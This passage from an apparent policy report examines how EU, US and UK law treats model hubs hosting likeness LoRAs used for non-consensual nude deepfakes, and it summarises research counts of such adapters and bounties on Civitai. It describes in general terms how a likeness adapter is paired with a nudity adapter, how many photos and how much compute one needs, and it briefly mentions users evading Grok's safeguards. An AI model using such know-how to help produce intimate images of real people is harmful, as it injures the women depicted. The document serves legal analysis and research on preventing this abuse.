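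A prosecutor could reply that the uploader is supplying the missing part of a system that everyone knows how to assemble. The argument is stronger for an adapter that comes with a workflow file and instructions for undressing someone in a photograph than for a bare likeness file, because the package has a clear purpose and needs little assembly. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. It notes that its existing guidelines on the Act's other prohibited practices are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

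The phrase "significant technical modification" matters just as much to the developer of the base model. Attaching a LoRA changes the model's weights, so in one sense it is always a technical modification, but it can take a single click. If regulators decide that loading a popular adapter is not significant, developers will have to treat other people's adapters as foreseeable misuse. Otherwise, a developer could comply with the ban by releasing a base model that is safe only until someone loads an adapter.

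#### When the hub is the provider

A hub that stores a file for someone else looks more like a distributor than a provider under the AI Act, which uses "distributor" for those who make another company's system available. The new ban forbids placing on the market, putting into service and use. Placing on the market means making something available in the EU for the first time, and a hub could argue that the uploader did that, if anyone did.

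This argument fails when the hub runs the model itself. Civitai's generator has an interface, carries Civitai's name and runs base models the company chose, so Civitai is presumably its provider. If the generator accepted the girlfriend's LoRA together with a nudity adapter, NCII would be a foreseeable result and would require no technical modification by the user. Civitai's ban on real people would count as a safeguard, but only to the extent that the company could detect a private woman's face. Spaces are harder to classify. The person who builds and names a Space looks like its provider, but Hugging Face supplies the hardware and the site where users find it. Bouchaud and Semenzin call for better moderation of Spaces but expressly draw no legal conclusion about the company.

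The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from most of its rules, but not from Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, which includes the nudification ban. A permissive licence is therefore no defence for a nudification Space. A LoRA on its own may fall outside the ban, but only because it is not a system.

#### Fines and the first day

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky points out, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a small hub with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €1.4 million. Hugging Face could not claim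 the lower maximum once Nvidia owned it, because the EU counts a parent company's staff and turnover when it decides whether a company is small.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still reachable in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most appeared to rely on tick boxes and warnings about consent. When ten sites were given a photorealistic picture of an invented person, none rejected it over its content, and six returned a nude image for free. This test can't prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the picture showed nobody real. Mantzarlis therefore argues that regulators need either full access to the sites' processing or a lawful way to test them with photographs donated for the purpose.

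At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ban plainly covers those sites because they provide a finished service. It is much less clear what the model's developer, or a hub that offers the weights for download, would have to do about such sites.

### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, applies even to a hub that only stores files. A host is not liable for what a user uploads if it doesn't know that the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Governments may not require it to monitor everything it stores. But under Article 16, even a small host must let anyone report illegal content electronically and must decide on each report in a timely and diligent way. A report must give the exact location of the file and explain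 why it is illegal. If a careful host could then see that the file is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the host is considered to know about it.

The former girlfriend could therefore report the LoRA's page, if she knew about it, but she would have difficulty explaining why the file is illegal. The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. That definition is broad enough to include a model file, but it depends on other laws to establish what is illegal. If the AI Act's ban doesn't cover an adapter on its own, she would need to rely on another law, such as a national right to one's own image.

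Data protection law may be her best choice because, unlike the laws about nudity, it doesn't depend on anyone having made a nude picture. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered when an AI model contains personal data. Its clearest example was a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that person. A likeness LoRA is the visual equivalent, so she has a good argument that the file itself is her personal data, that the uploader had no lawful basis for publishing it and that the hub must erase it. The Court of Justice strengthened this argument in December 2025 in *Russmedia*, a case about a fake advertisement on an online marketplace that offered a woman's sexual services. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement and could not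 use its protection as a host to avoid its data protection duties. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in court against a model hub.

Enforcement is the weak point. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, argues that data protection law already forbids such images clearly enough, but that enforcement mostly depends on victims noticing and complaining. Operators are often anonymous or based abroad, and images have to be erased one web address and one person at a time. The brief also points out that neither the DSA nor data protection law sets a fixed deadline for removal.

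The DSA's strongest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those services must assess and reduce the risks they create, including the risk of gender-based violence. Hugging Face, with 18 million users worldwide, appears to fall below that threshold, although the DSA counts visitors as well as account holders. On the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps under the DSA, but it did not announce any questions to a model hub.

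### What the Take It Down Act covers

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. This includes a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. Since May 2026, the Act has also required covered platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

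Any public site that mainly provides a forum for user-generated content is a covered platform. Civitai very probably qualifies because it has image galleries and comments. Hugging Face could argue that it is mainly a software repository, although its users generate nearly everything on it.

Neither site would have to remove the girlfriend's LoRA under this Act, because the duty applies only to an "intimate visual depiction". A lawyer could try to argue that a LoRA file qualifies, because the Act borrows its definition from older federal statutes, in which a visual depiction includes data on a computer disk that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". But Congress was writing about files such as photographs, where converting the data yields a particular picture, and a LoRA contains no particular picture. This LoRA was also trained on photographs in which she was clothed, so its data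 doesn't depict the nudity that the definition requires.

The Act would help her only after someone had made and posted a nude picture of her. She could then have the hub remove the picture from its gallery within two days, but the file used to make it would remain on the hub.

### Section 230 and the state laws on tools

A hub facing a claim under state law can usually invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If the former girlfriend sued the hub in a state court for invasion of privacy, the hub would reply that the man provided the LoRA and the hub only published it. That defence would probably succeed even if the hub had ignored her report of the file, because Section 230 has no equivalent of the DSA's rule on knowledge.

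Section 230's protection doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, including those over CSAM. It also has an exception for intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that this exception includes a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's likeness. The federal appeals court that covers California reads the exception more narrowly. Even under the Philadelphia court's reading, the right mostly helps people whose likeness has commercial value, so an actress would gain more from the ruling than a private woman.

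A service also loses Section 230 protection for information that it helped to create or develop. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a housing site lost protection for questions it required users to answer, which allegedly led to unlawful discrimination. A hub that trains a LoRA on its own servers, or runs it and returns a nude picture, has a much weaker claim to protection than one that merely hosts the LoRA, because its own machines produce the material at issue. How Section 230 applies to generated images is still contested.

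California and Minnesota have acted against more than the images themselves. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen nudification sites under California's general law on unfair business practices. California then passed AB 621, which also covers businesses that supply such operators. If a company receives evidence that it is supporting a deepfake pornography service and doesn't stop within thirty days, the law presumes it responsible. A hub that hosts a working undressing Space could be such a supplier. The girlfriend's LoRA is a file rather than a service, so AB 621 seems not to cover it either.

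Minnesota's law is the most ambitious. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it. An early version of the bill, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* (2025), forbids anyone who controls a website or program from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image. The enacted law also covers all three, according to *Act Summary Chapter 72*, a summary by legislative staff (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). It exempts tools that require a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill. An injured person can claim damages, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts at $500,000 per violation.

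The word "download" matters for a hub because it could extend the law to a file that the hub never runs. It is unclear whether the law's other terms cover the girlfriend's LoRA. Under the law, to nudify means to create a realistic image showing an intimate part that an original picture of the person did not show. A LoRA used with a text prompt doesn't edit an original picture, although she could argue that the training photographs were the originals. The hub could answer that combining two adapters with a base model takes technical skill. The software's ease of use weakens that answer, because picking two adapters from a menu and typing a sentence takes very little of the judgement that an experienced artist uses throughout the work.

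The courts may never answer these questions. xAI, which makes the Grok image generator, sued in July 2026, arguing that Minnesota's law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. The US Justice Department supported the challenge (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October, an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). That order does not decide whether the law is constitutional.

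### The UK's offences for tools

British law has the clearest wording on tools, at least for child abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The definition includes any program or electronic information made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The term "electronic information" seems to have been chosen to cover model files, and an adapter can qualify without being a complete system. A LoRA trained for this purpose would be illegal to possess even if its owner had never made an image with it.

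An adapter trained on clothed photographs to reproduce an ordinary child's face is a harder case. It would help an abuser, but a prosecutor would have to show that someone made or adapted it to produce abuse imagery. That would be difficult if its description was neutral and its previews were not indecent, unless messages or other files revealed the purpose.

In the same bill, the government added a way for authorised testers to check whether a model can produce abuse images, because producing them is a crime even when done to test a model. The EU's recitals similarly allow for testing where national law provides a defence. Without such permission, a hub that tests a suspicious file by generating these images risks prosecution.

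For adults, the government announced in December 2025 that it would ban the creation and supply of nudification tools, and in January it said it would do so through the Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers described the target as tools designed to create intimate images without consent. The girlfriend's LoRA would probably fall outside that description, because its maker designed it to reproduce her face, while someone else designed the nudity adapter to draw bodies of no particular person.

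In October 2026, Shultz and colleagues listed the UK's new requirement to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours among recently enacted rules. The government had added that requirement to the bill containing the two tool offences, so those offences should now be enacted too. They may not yet be in force, however, because British offences often take effect only when ministers issue a further order.

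The UK also punishes the person who makes the picture. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. This closes the gap that the EU measures leave for private use. The offence would cover a bounty that asked for a nude picture of the former girlfriend. It probably wouldn't cover a bounty that asked only for a LoRA of her face, because that is a request for a file, not a picture.

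The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services with user-generated content, including hubs, to assess the risk of illegal material and to remove that material quickly once they know about it. If supplying a certain kind of file is a crime, the file can count as illegal material. Civitai responded to the Act by blocking visitors from the UK in July 2025.

### One file under six regimes

The answers for the girlfriend's LoRA depend heavily on whether the hub stores it or runs it.

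| Regime | What it mainly targets | If the hub only stores the LoRA | If the hub runs it and a nude image results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | AI systems, their providers and professional users | Probably not covered | Covered, unless safeguards were adequate |
| EU hosting and data protection rules | Hosts that know of illegal content; holders of personal data | Removal after a report is likely but untested | The protection for hosts is doubtful |
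| Take It Down Act | Published images and those who publish them | Not covered | Removal within 48 hours of her request, if published |
| Section 230 | Protects hosts from many claims | Protection probably holds | Protection is much weaker |
| Minnesota law (on hold) | Services that let users nudify | Arguable | Probably covered |
| UK offences for adult images | People who make images; suppliers of tools designed for it | Probably not covered | The user is liable; the hub may be |

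No regulator or court had publicly penalised a model hub over a likeness adapter by early December 2026. Hugging Face had been the subject of a US senator's letter and a referral in France, but neither was a penalty. Enforcement has concentrated on websites whose purpose is obvious, such as nudification sites. San Francisco has filed lawsuits, New York prosecutors have seized domains, and the British regulator Ofcom has fined the operator of one nudification site £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages. The EU ban is only days old, so it is too early to expect a case under it. But likeness adapters have been on the hubs since 2022, so the lack of cases under older laws is more informative.

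### The argument over liability of hosts

The main reason for holding hosts liable is that they are easier to reach than anyone else. The uploader may use a false name, and the person who makes the picture does it on a private computer. The hub has staff, a bank account and a record of every download. It can also act before the harm happens, whereas removing a finished picture comes too late to stop people from copying it.

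Shultz and colleagues want to go further than the present rules on notices by imposing due-diligence duties on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars, along with liability for "failure to prevent" on the British model. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, for example, a company is liable when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar rule for hubs would require the company to prove it had looked for abusive adapters, so the victim would no longer have to find each one.

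Their audit of the European Parliament gives some support to this approach. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and found results connected with sexual deepfakes for 50 of them, 46 of whom were women. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on what the brief calls gateway sites, which put a link to a nudification app beside a politician's portrait or biography. Such a page need not contain any illegal pictures, but it gives visitors both a target and a tool. A hub's page for a likeness LoRA is similar, and a law that applies only once an illegal picture exists covers neither kind of page.

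Hosts reply that they can't know what every file does. Legal risk for every model would encourage them to delete anything doubtful, including medical and artistic models that show naked bodies. Small hubs might close or leave a country, as Civitai left the UK. These are good objections to strict liability, under which a host is liable for every abusive file even if it didn't know about the abuse, but they are weaker against a duty to take reasonable steps. Checking whether an adapter's title, tags and previews point to a real person takes much less work than testing everything the adapter can generate, and Civitai already does some of this checking.

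The dual-use objection is more serious because it would apply even if a hub could inspect every file perfectly. A likeness adapter can make a portrait or a pornographic picture, and a photo editor can remove a stranger from the background or the clothes from a person. Critics of tool bans would rather punish the person who misuses the tool, as the law generally does with cameras. xAI has taken this approach and begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people. MultiState notes that Minnesota's law is open to constitutional challenge because it regulates access to software instead of unlawful conduct.

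The usual reply is that tools differ in how many lawful uses they have. A base model has millions, while a LoRA of one private woman has very few that she wouldn't know about, and she can consent if she wants it online. Requiring the uploader to prove her consent would therefore place little burden on lawful users. This reply is less convincing for politicians and film stars, whose faces people use in satire and commentary without asking, and least convincing for adapters that supply nudity or a sexual act, since people can lawfully use them to draw invented adults.

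This points to a narrower rule than either side usually proposes. The law could require a hub to remove a likeness adapter of a private person within a fixed time of her complaint, whatever its preview images show, unless the uploader proves that she consented. That would cover the girlfriend's LoRA without requiring the hub to predict what strangers will do with the file or making the hub responsible for every base model it stores. She would still have to discover the file first. The rule would also not cover a user who uploads her photograph directly to an image editor, so in that case the duty has to fall on whoever runs the editor.

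## Counts of what the hubs host

The work such a rule would create for a hub depends on how many likeness adapters it hosts and whose faces they reproduce. Three research teams have counted these adapters, mainly on Civitai, where anyone can collect uploaders' labels through the site's API. All three finished collecting data before Civitai banned depictions of real people in May 2025.

### Celebrity models on Civitai

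Hawkins and colleagues collected the public data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They also hand-labelled a smaller set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face to see how often people used Stable Diffusion and Flux to copy real faces. They then compared the files with the sites' rules and looked at how hard such files are to make. They generated no images, since testing the files would have meant making deepfakes.

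The tag search returned 34,439 models with a total of 14,908,183 downloads. Uploaders had tagged 80% of the models as LoRAs. The oldest model dated from November 2022, and almost 2,400 were added in December 2024. The average file had about 430 downloads. The hundred most popular files accounted for roughly 1.4 million downloads, so a moderator who checked only those files would have covered about a tenth of all downloads.

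For the hand-labelled set, the team searched both sites for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. They dropped the developers' own models and little-used files, which on Civitai meant those with fewer than 250 downloads. From Civitai they kept only LoRAs. That left 15,349 models. They counted a model as a deepfake model if its title or description referred to an identifiable person, by name or through a character an actor had played, and they excluded models that drew only cartoon versions. About 2,080 qualified, and 96% of those depicted women. Only 197 were on Hugging Face, then a minor host for such files.

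Real people were the subject of 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the Flux models. On Civitai, the share of newly uploaded Flux LoRAs that depicted real people rose month by month after Flux's release in August 2024, reaching 44.3% that December.

The 44.3% describes only files that had "Flux" in their names and reached 250 downloads quickly. The team submitted its paper on 22 January 2025, so a LoRA uploaded in December had at most about seven weeks to reach that threshold. The figure may be too high for Flux LoRAs as a whole, because someone who already offers an actress's face for Stable Diffusion has a reason to put "Flux" in the title of the new version. It could also be too low if likeness files take longer than others to attract downloads.

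### Two other counts, and why the totals differ

The earliest of the three counts is in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images posted by 15 December 2023. The researchers measured deepfakes in two ways. First, they had ChatGPT sort the 500 most common model tags into themes, and two team members corrected the results. They found that 23.5% of models had a tag in the "Deepfakes" theme. But the theme included "realism" and "model" as well as "celebrity" and "actress", so the figure must include photorealistic models that depict nobody in particular. Second, they counted the models that Civitai itself flagged as depicting real people, which came to 15.5%. The flag is the better measure, although it also depends on uploaders being honest.

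The share of images classed as deepfakes also depends on how they are counted. By tags, a third of all images on the site belonged to the deepfake theme, whose typical tags included "realistic". Counting only images made with a model that had the real-person flag gives 5.5%.

A year later, Wagner and Cetinić collected a much larger set for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, covering 231,252 models, of which 221,304 were adapters, and 40.6 million images. Civitai had flagged 33,804 of the adapters as depicting a "person of interest", apparently the same flag that Wei and colleagues used. The paper appeared in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, but its data end in January 2025.

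| Count | Civitai data up to | What identified a real person | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, by theme | December 2023 | Tags sorted by ChatGPT | 20,490 | 23.5% of models |
| Wei and colleagues, by flag | December 2023 | Civitai's real-person flag | 13,516 | 15.5% of models |
| Hawkins and colleagues, by tag | December 2024 | The "Celebrity" tag | 34,439 | About 15% of the January 2025 catalogue |
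| Hawkins and colleagues, by hand | December 2024 | Titles and descriptions | 1,884 | 18.5% of the LoRAs they labelled |
| *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* | January 2025 | Civitai's real-person flag | 33,804 | 15.3% of adapters |

The two largest totals are only 2% apart, but they count files with different labels, and neither study reports how many files had both. Still, Civitai seems to have had at least 34,000 likeness models at the start of 2025. Wei and colleagues found far fewer mainly because they looked thirteen months earlier. Over those months, the number of flagged files grew 2.5-fold while the whole catalogue grew 2.7-fold.

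Likeness adapters therefore made up about the same share of Civitai at both dates. This qualifies Hawkins and colleagues' suggestion that the release of Flux sped up the making of deepfake models. More such models did appear each month, but other uploads also increased. The share within Flux could have risen partly because people who already made likeness adapters had moved to a better base model.

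Hawkins and colleagues call the celebrity models extremely popular, while Wei and colleagues found that models of real people averaged 582 downloads, against 1,539 for other models, and received fewer favourites, comments and tips. Both can be true, because the large total audience comes from the number of files, most of which have few users.

### Whom the files depict

Of the hundred most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Nearly half of the models depicted people in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities.

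Women are the most common subject on Civitai, and the imbalance is greater among likeness adapters. Wagner and Cetinić used software to estimate the sex of people in a sample of about 40,000 images from the site and found six women for every man. In the files that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, the ratio was 27 to one. The 2023 data are less lopsided, with men making up about 15% of the models of film and television actors. The later sample's download threshold may explain some of the difference between the two datasets, because files of men attract fewer downloads and more of them would have fallen below it.

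Many of the "celebrities" were not famous in the usual sense. More than a thousand of the models had Instagram tags, and several hundred more had tags for YouTube, Twitch or TikTok. One woman whose face was available under the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone like her has enough public photographs to train a LoRA, but probably no agent or lawyer to look for LoRAs made from them.

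The other two teams used language models to extract names and guess professions. Wei and colleagues identified 8,297 people from the descriptions of about three-quarters of the flagged models, and found no wrong occupations when they checked a hundred models by hand. Wagner and Cetinić identified 16,078 people a year later but didn't report a similar check. In both datasets, performers were by far the largest group and politicians were rare. Wei and colleagues found only 841 images of politicians among roughly 149,000 made with real-person models. The argument that a ban on likeness adapters would suppress political satire therefore applies to only a very small part of what people were making.

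None of these counts indicates how many files depict private people. A man who uploads a LoRA of his former girlfriend has no reason to tag it "Celebrity", and a language model that looks for known names and occupations has little information to identify her by. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent in any of the model descriptions they examined.

### How much of it is sexual

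It is harder to establish how many of these adapters people use to make NCII. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and about 9% (2,975) with a tag for pornographic performers. They tagged only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw". In the hand-labelled set, about one likeness model in eight also counted as sexual, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography.

Civitai at the time judged likeness files by their preview pictures, so uploaders had good reason to be discreet about sexual uses. Some were open anyway, including one who wrote that the training pictures were explicit and that the results tended to be explicit too. Others asked users not to make nudes but did nothing technical to stop them. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that many of the models were intended for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The metadata support this for a minority of the models, and show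 only that the rest reproduce a face.

The labels on other files are also a poor guide to the images people make with them. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the images rated not safe for work came from models without that label. Users made them through prompts or with models that uploaders had not labelled as sexual. About 10% of the images made with models of actresses had the rating, as did about 16% of those made with models of streamers, despite Civitai's rules on what real people may wear in images. Civitai's mature ratings start at revealing clothes, so some of these images may have been fairly mild. The figures also cover only images that people chose to post on Civitai.

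Wagner and Cetinić prompted the site's ten most downloaded full checkpoints with the single word "woman", and the resulting images were mostly nude. The word "man" often produced someone in professional clothes. A user who adds a likeness LoRA to one of these checkpoints may therefore not need a second adapter to produce nudity. Many of the thirty most downloaded adapters were also pornographic, and the name of one referred to undressing people.

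Some adapter files also contain the captions of the pictures used in training. Wagner and Cetinić searched for these in the 40,000 most downloaded files. About half of the files with readable captions had at least one sexual term, and 5.6% had terms for sexualised drawings of children. Most of the captions matched the output of software developed for anime pictures. People also use that software on photographs, so the terms alone don't establish whether a file was trained on drawings or on photographs of real people.

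Civitai was evidently able to keep out some kinds of file when it tried. Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to produce photorealistic images of children, and thought the company enforced its rule against such models well. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM and removing five to ten models a month.

### What a likeness adapter costs to make

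Hawkins and colleagues used model descriptions and online tutorials to estimate what it takes to make an adapter depicting a particular person. A Flux LoRA needs 20 to 30 pictures of the person, although the makers of some popular models used about 200. According to one video tutorial, an adapter can be made in fifteen minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is at the expensive end of what gamers buy. That time presumably doesn't include finding and captioning the pictures.

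People without such a card could rent one or have Civitai train the adapter. Civitai charges 500 Buzz to train a default Stable Diffusion LoRA, or 50 cents at the price Hawkins and colleagues give ($5 for 5,000 Buzz).

Because a LoRA costs so little to make, deleting one from a hub has a limited effect, but it helps some victims more than others. Photographs of a film actress are easy to find, so if a hub deletes her LoRA, anyone who wants it back can make another in an evening. Photographs of a private woman are usually hard for strangers to find. If her former boyfriend has thirty and publishes a LoRA trained on them, strangers can make pictures of her that they could not have made otherwise. If the hub deletes that file before many people have downloaded it, strangers can't easily replace it.

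### A few busy accounts and many quiet ones

The 34,439 celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, an average of about twelve each, but very few accounts were close to that average. One account had uploaded 975 models, and 1,397 accounts, about half, had uploaded only one.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning users could help slow the flow of models, because a small group makes many of them. In their data, the busiest account supplied 2.8% of the models, and the 1,397 accounts with a single upload together supplied 4.1%. The remaining 1,406 accounts supplied the other 93%, an average of about 23 models each.

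The effect of banning the busiest accounts depends on how the models were divided among those 1,406 accounts, which the study does not report. If all the accounts were about equally active, banning the top hundred would remove 9% of the models. If a hundred accounts posted nearly all the models and the others posted two each, the same ban would remove 88%. The actual share must be somewhere between these figures, but the published numbers don't narrow it further. Since no account had more than 975 models, Civitai would have had to ban at least eighteen accounts to remove half of the catalogue.

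Banning busy accounts would probably do more to prevent future uploads than to remove existing ones. Someone who has made hundreds of LoRAs has a routine, a collection of training pictures and followers, and a ban would take away at least the followers. Wei and colleagues found that people who shared deepfake models were more central in Civitai's network of followers than people who shared no abusive models, so their uploads would have reached more users. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and such recognition may have mattered more than money, since tips on all 34,439 models came to about $1,500, or four cents a model. Bounties were a separate source of income, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most were for LoRAs.

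A ban aimed at accounts with many uploads would miss the half of uploaders who posted once, and banned users can open new accounts. Such a ban would also protect private people least, because someone who trains a LoRA of a classmate or former partner has one target in mind and is much more likely to have uploaded one model than hundreds. To catch that model, a hub has to examine the upload itself or act quickly on a complaint.

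### What the counts leave out

Each total counts only files that were online when the researchers looked, so it leaves out anything that Civitai or the uploader had already deleted. It also depends on uploaders' labels. Some uploaders will have put the "Celebrity" tag on files that didn't fit it, but more files were probably missing the tag than wrongly given it, since it attracts moderators as well as users and uploaders therefore have a reason to leave it off.

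Downloads are a poor measure of harm because one person may make ten thousand pictures with a LoRA and another may never open it. People also post very little of what they make to the site. In the 2023 data, the average real-person model had 582 downloads but only 11 posted images. The ratio was about the same for other models, so it does not by itself suggest that users of likeness adapters were hiding their work. Still, nearly all of the use happened where researchers could not count it. Download counts also exclude people who run an adapter on someone else's server without saving the file.

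Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) give a later count in *Monet*, with data up to 31 May 2026. They searched eight hubs, including Civitai, Hugging Face and Tensor.Art, using 99 keywords based on the hubs' own rules. They then used a language model to identify image models whose descriptions advertised something the rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 such models, 95% of them LoRAs. Three-quarters were sexual, and only 935 reproduced a real person.

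The difference between 935 and the earlier 34,439 does not show that Civitai's ban worked. People usually name a likeness adapter after its subject, and a search for general words such as "nudify" won't find a file whose page gives only a woman's name. When Wang and colleagues checked their classifier against human judgements on 500 models, it was right about 90% of the time, but it tended to miss real people, among other things, especially when a name was uncommon or deliberately misspelled. The team also counted every version of a model and every copy on another hub separately. They describe their overall total as a lower bound, and for likeness adapters it is probably far below the true number. Repeating the original count on Civitai would not show whether the ban worked either, because people who want to keep a banned file online will avoid the "Celebrity" tag.

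*Monet* adds some findings to the earlier studies. Sixteen of the likeness models targeted particular online creators, and the uploaders wrote in the descriptions that they had trained these models on the creators' own social media posts. Two companies that rent out image generation offered 3,930 of the harmful models on their servers, so their customers could use them without being counted in any hub's download figures. The uploads again came from many accounts, 7,372 across the eight hubs, and only 14 accounts had more than a hundred models each.

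People also exchange likeness adapters outside hub catalogues. Butler (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed about 282,000 comments on the anonymous message board 4chan and 78,000 Reddit posts from June to November 2025, just after Civitai's ban. The 4chan comments included 156 LoRA files that targeted 141 female celebrities. That is about one file a day, compared with nearly eighty a day on Civitai in December 2024. Researchers can count the files on 4chan because the board is public, but files shared in private chats appear in neither count.

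## What users ask for, and live tests of hosted tools

Uploads show demand only indirectly, because someone who posts a LoRA of an actress is guessing that other people will want it. Two studies have examined requests directly. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer's *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers Civitai's bounties, in which users publicly offer payment for a file or a picture. For an AI Forensics report, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image editors on Hugging Face and recorded what visitors asked for. The two sets of requests were very different, and one likely reason is that anyone could read the bounties.

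### Civitai's bounty board

Ghosh and her co-authors tried to collect every bounty that Civitai listed publicly between 15 October 2023, soon after the feature's launch, and 30 January 2025. Their software opened each page twice, once with mature pictures blurred, which showed Civitai's rating for each picture but hid the web addresses of the explicit ones, and once with blurring off, which showed all the addresses. The team kept the 4,847 bounties for which both visits worked.

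A bounty has a title, a description, usually some example pictures, and a reward in Buzz. Other users submit entries, and the requester chooses one or more winners. About 84% of the bounties had ended with an award, and 14% had expired.

The most common request was for a LoRA (2,984 bounties, or 62%), followed by images (1,475). A LoRA lets the requester and anyone else who obtains the file make pictures indefinitely, whereas a finished picture satisfies only one request.

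Bounties for "not safe for work" (NSFW) material paid $6.00 on average and the rest paid $5.30, for a total of about $27,300. Comments on the bounty pages suggest that some requesters also paid extra entrants privately, so the real total was probably higher. The rewards were small, but far larger than the four cents in tips that the average celebrity model on the site had earned.

### How the team sorted the requests

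Civitai rates pictures on a scale from PG to XXX. The team counted a bounty as NSFW if any of its example pictures was rated R or above, reasoning that even one such picture shows what the requester would accept. By this measure, 43% of bounties were NSFW, and 17% had at least one XXX picture. The R rating also covers graphic violence, so a few of these requests may not have been sexual. For comparison, the team ran OpenAI's automated moderation service on the same pictures, and it flagged only 31% of the bounties that had example pictures.

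Example pictures can be misleading, since a requester can post a mild photograph and ask for pornography in the text. To catch such cases, a member of the team read 150 bounties and sorted them into eight themes, including fictional characters, art styles and deepfakes of real people. The team then compared two language models with these labels. GPT-4.1 matched them more closely, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team used it to sort all 2,752 bounties whose pictures were mild.

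The same method failed on the explicit bounties because the language models refused to process the pictures. For those, the team gave GPT-4.1 only the title and description and asked whether the request seemed to target a real person. A human then checked every bounty marked as a deepfake and rejected 16 of the 315 in the mild group and 7 of the 31 in the explicit group, leaving 299 and 24, or 323 in total.

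Ghosh and colleagues had one person do all of the manual labelling, because much of the material was disturbing and they wanted to expose as few people to it as possible. Without a second reader's labels to compare, they couldn't estimate how often the first reader made mistakes. A larger worry is that the reader checked only the requests GPT-4.1 had flagged, so the count leaves out any real people the model missed. The model probably missed more of them in the explicit group, where it couldn't see the pictures and a requester might never have typed a name.

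The figure of 24 explicit deepfake requests is probably too low for another reason. In the mild group, GPT-4.1 was instructed to check for real people first and sexual content second. A bounty with a clothed photograph of an actress and a description asking for nudes would therefore be counted among the 299 deepfakes with mild pictures. Requesters had good reason to choose clothed examples, since Civitai already banned sexual images of real people.

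### Requests for real people

Overall, 48% of bounties were NSFW, including those that asked for sexual material only in their text. The weekly NSFW share passed half in September 2024 and kept rising. Fictional characters were the next largest theme, at 30%. Requests for real people made up 6.7%, less than half of likeness adapters' share of Civitai's catalogue at about the same time.

Users post bounties for things they can't already find. The site had some 34,000 likeness models, so a user who wanted a well-known actress could usually download a model of her for free. The bounties therefore reflect only the demand that the catalogue had not met, and don't mean that users cared less about real people than the catalogue suggests.

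Of the 323 requests, 289 were for women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person. The other two concerned several people or nobody in particular. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake bounties, compared with 49% of the NSFW ones. Banning those requesters would still have left nearly half of the deepfake bounties.

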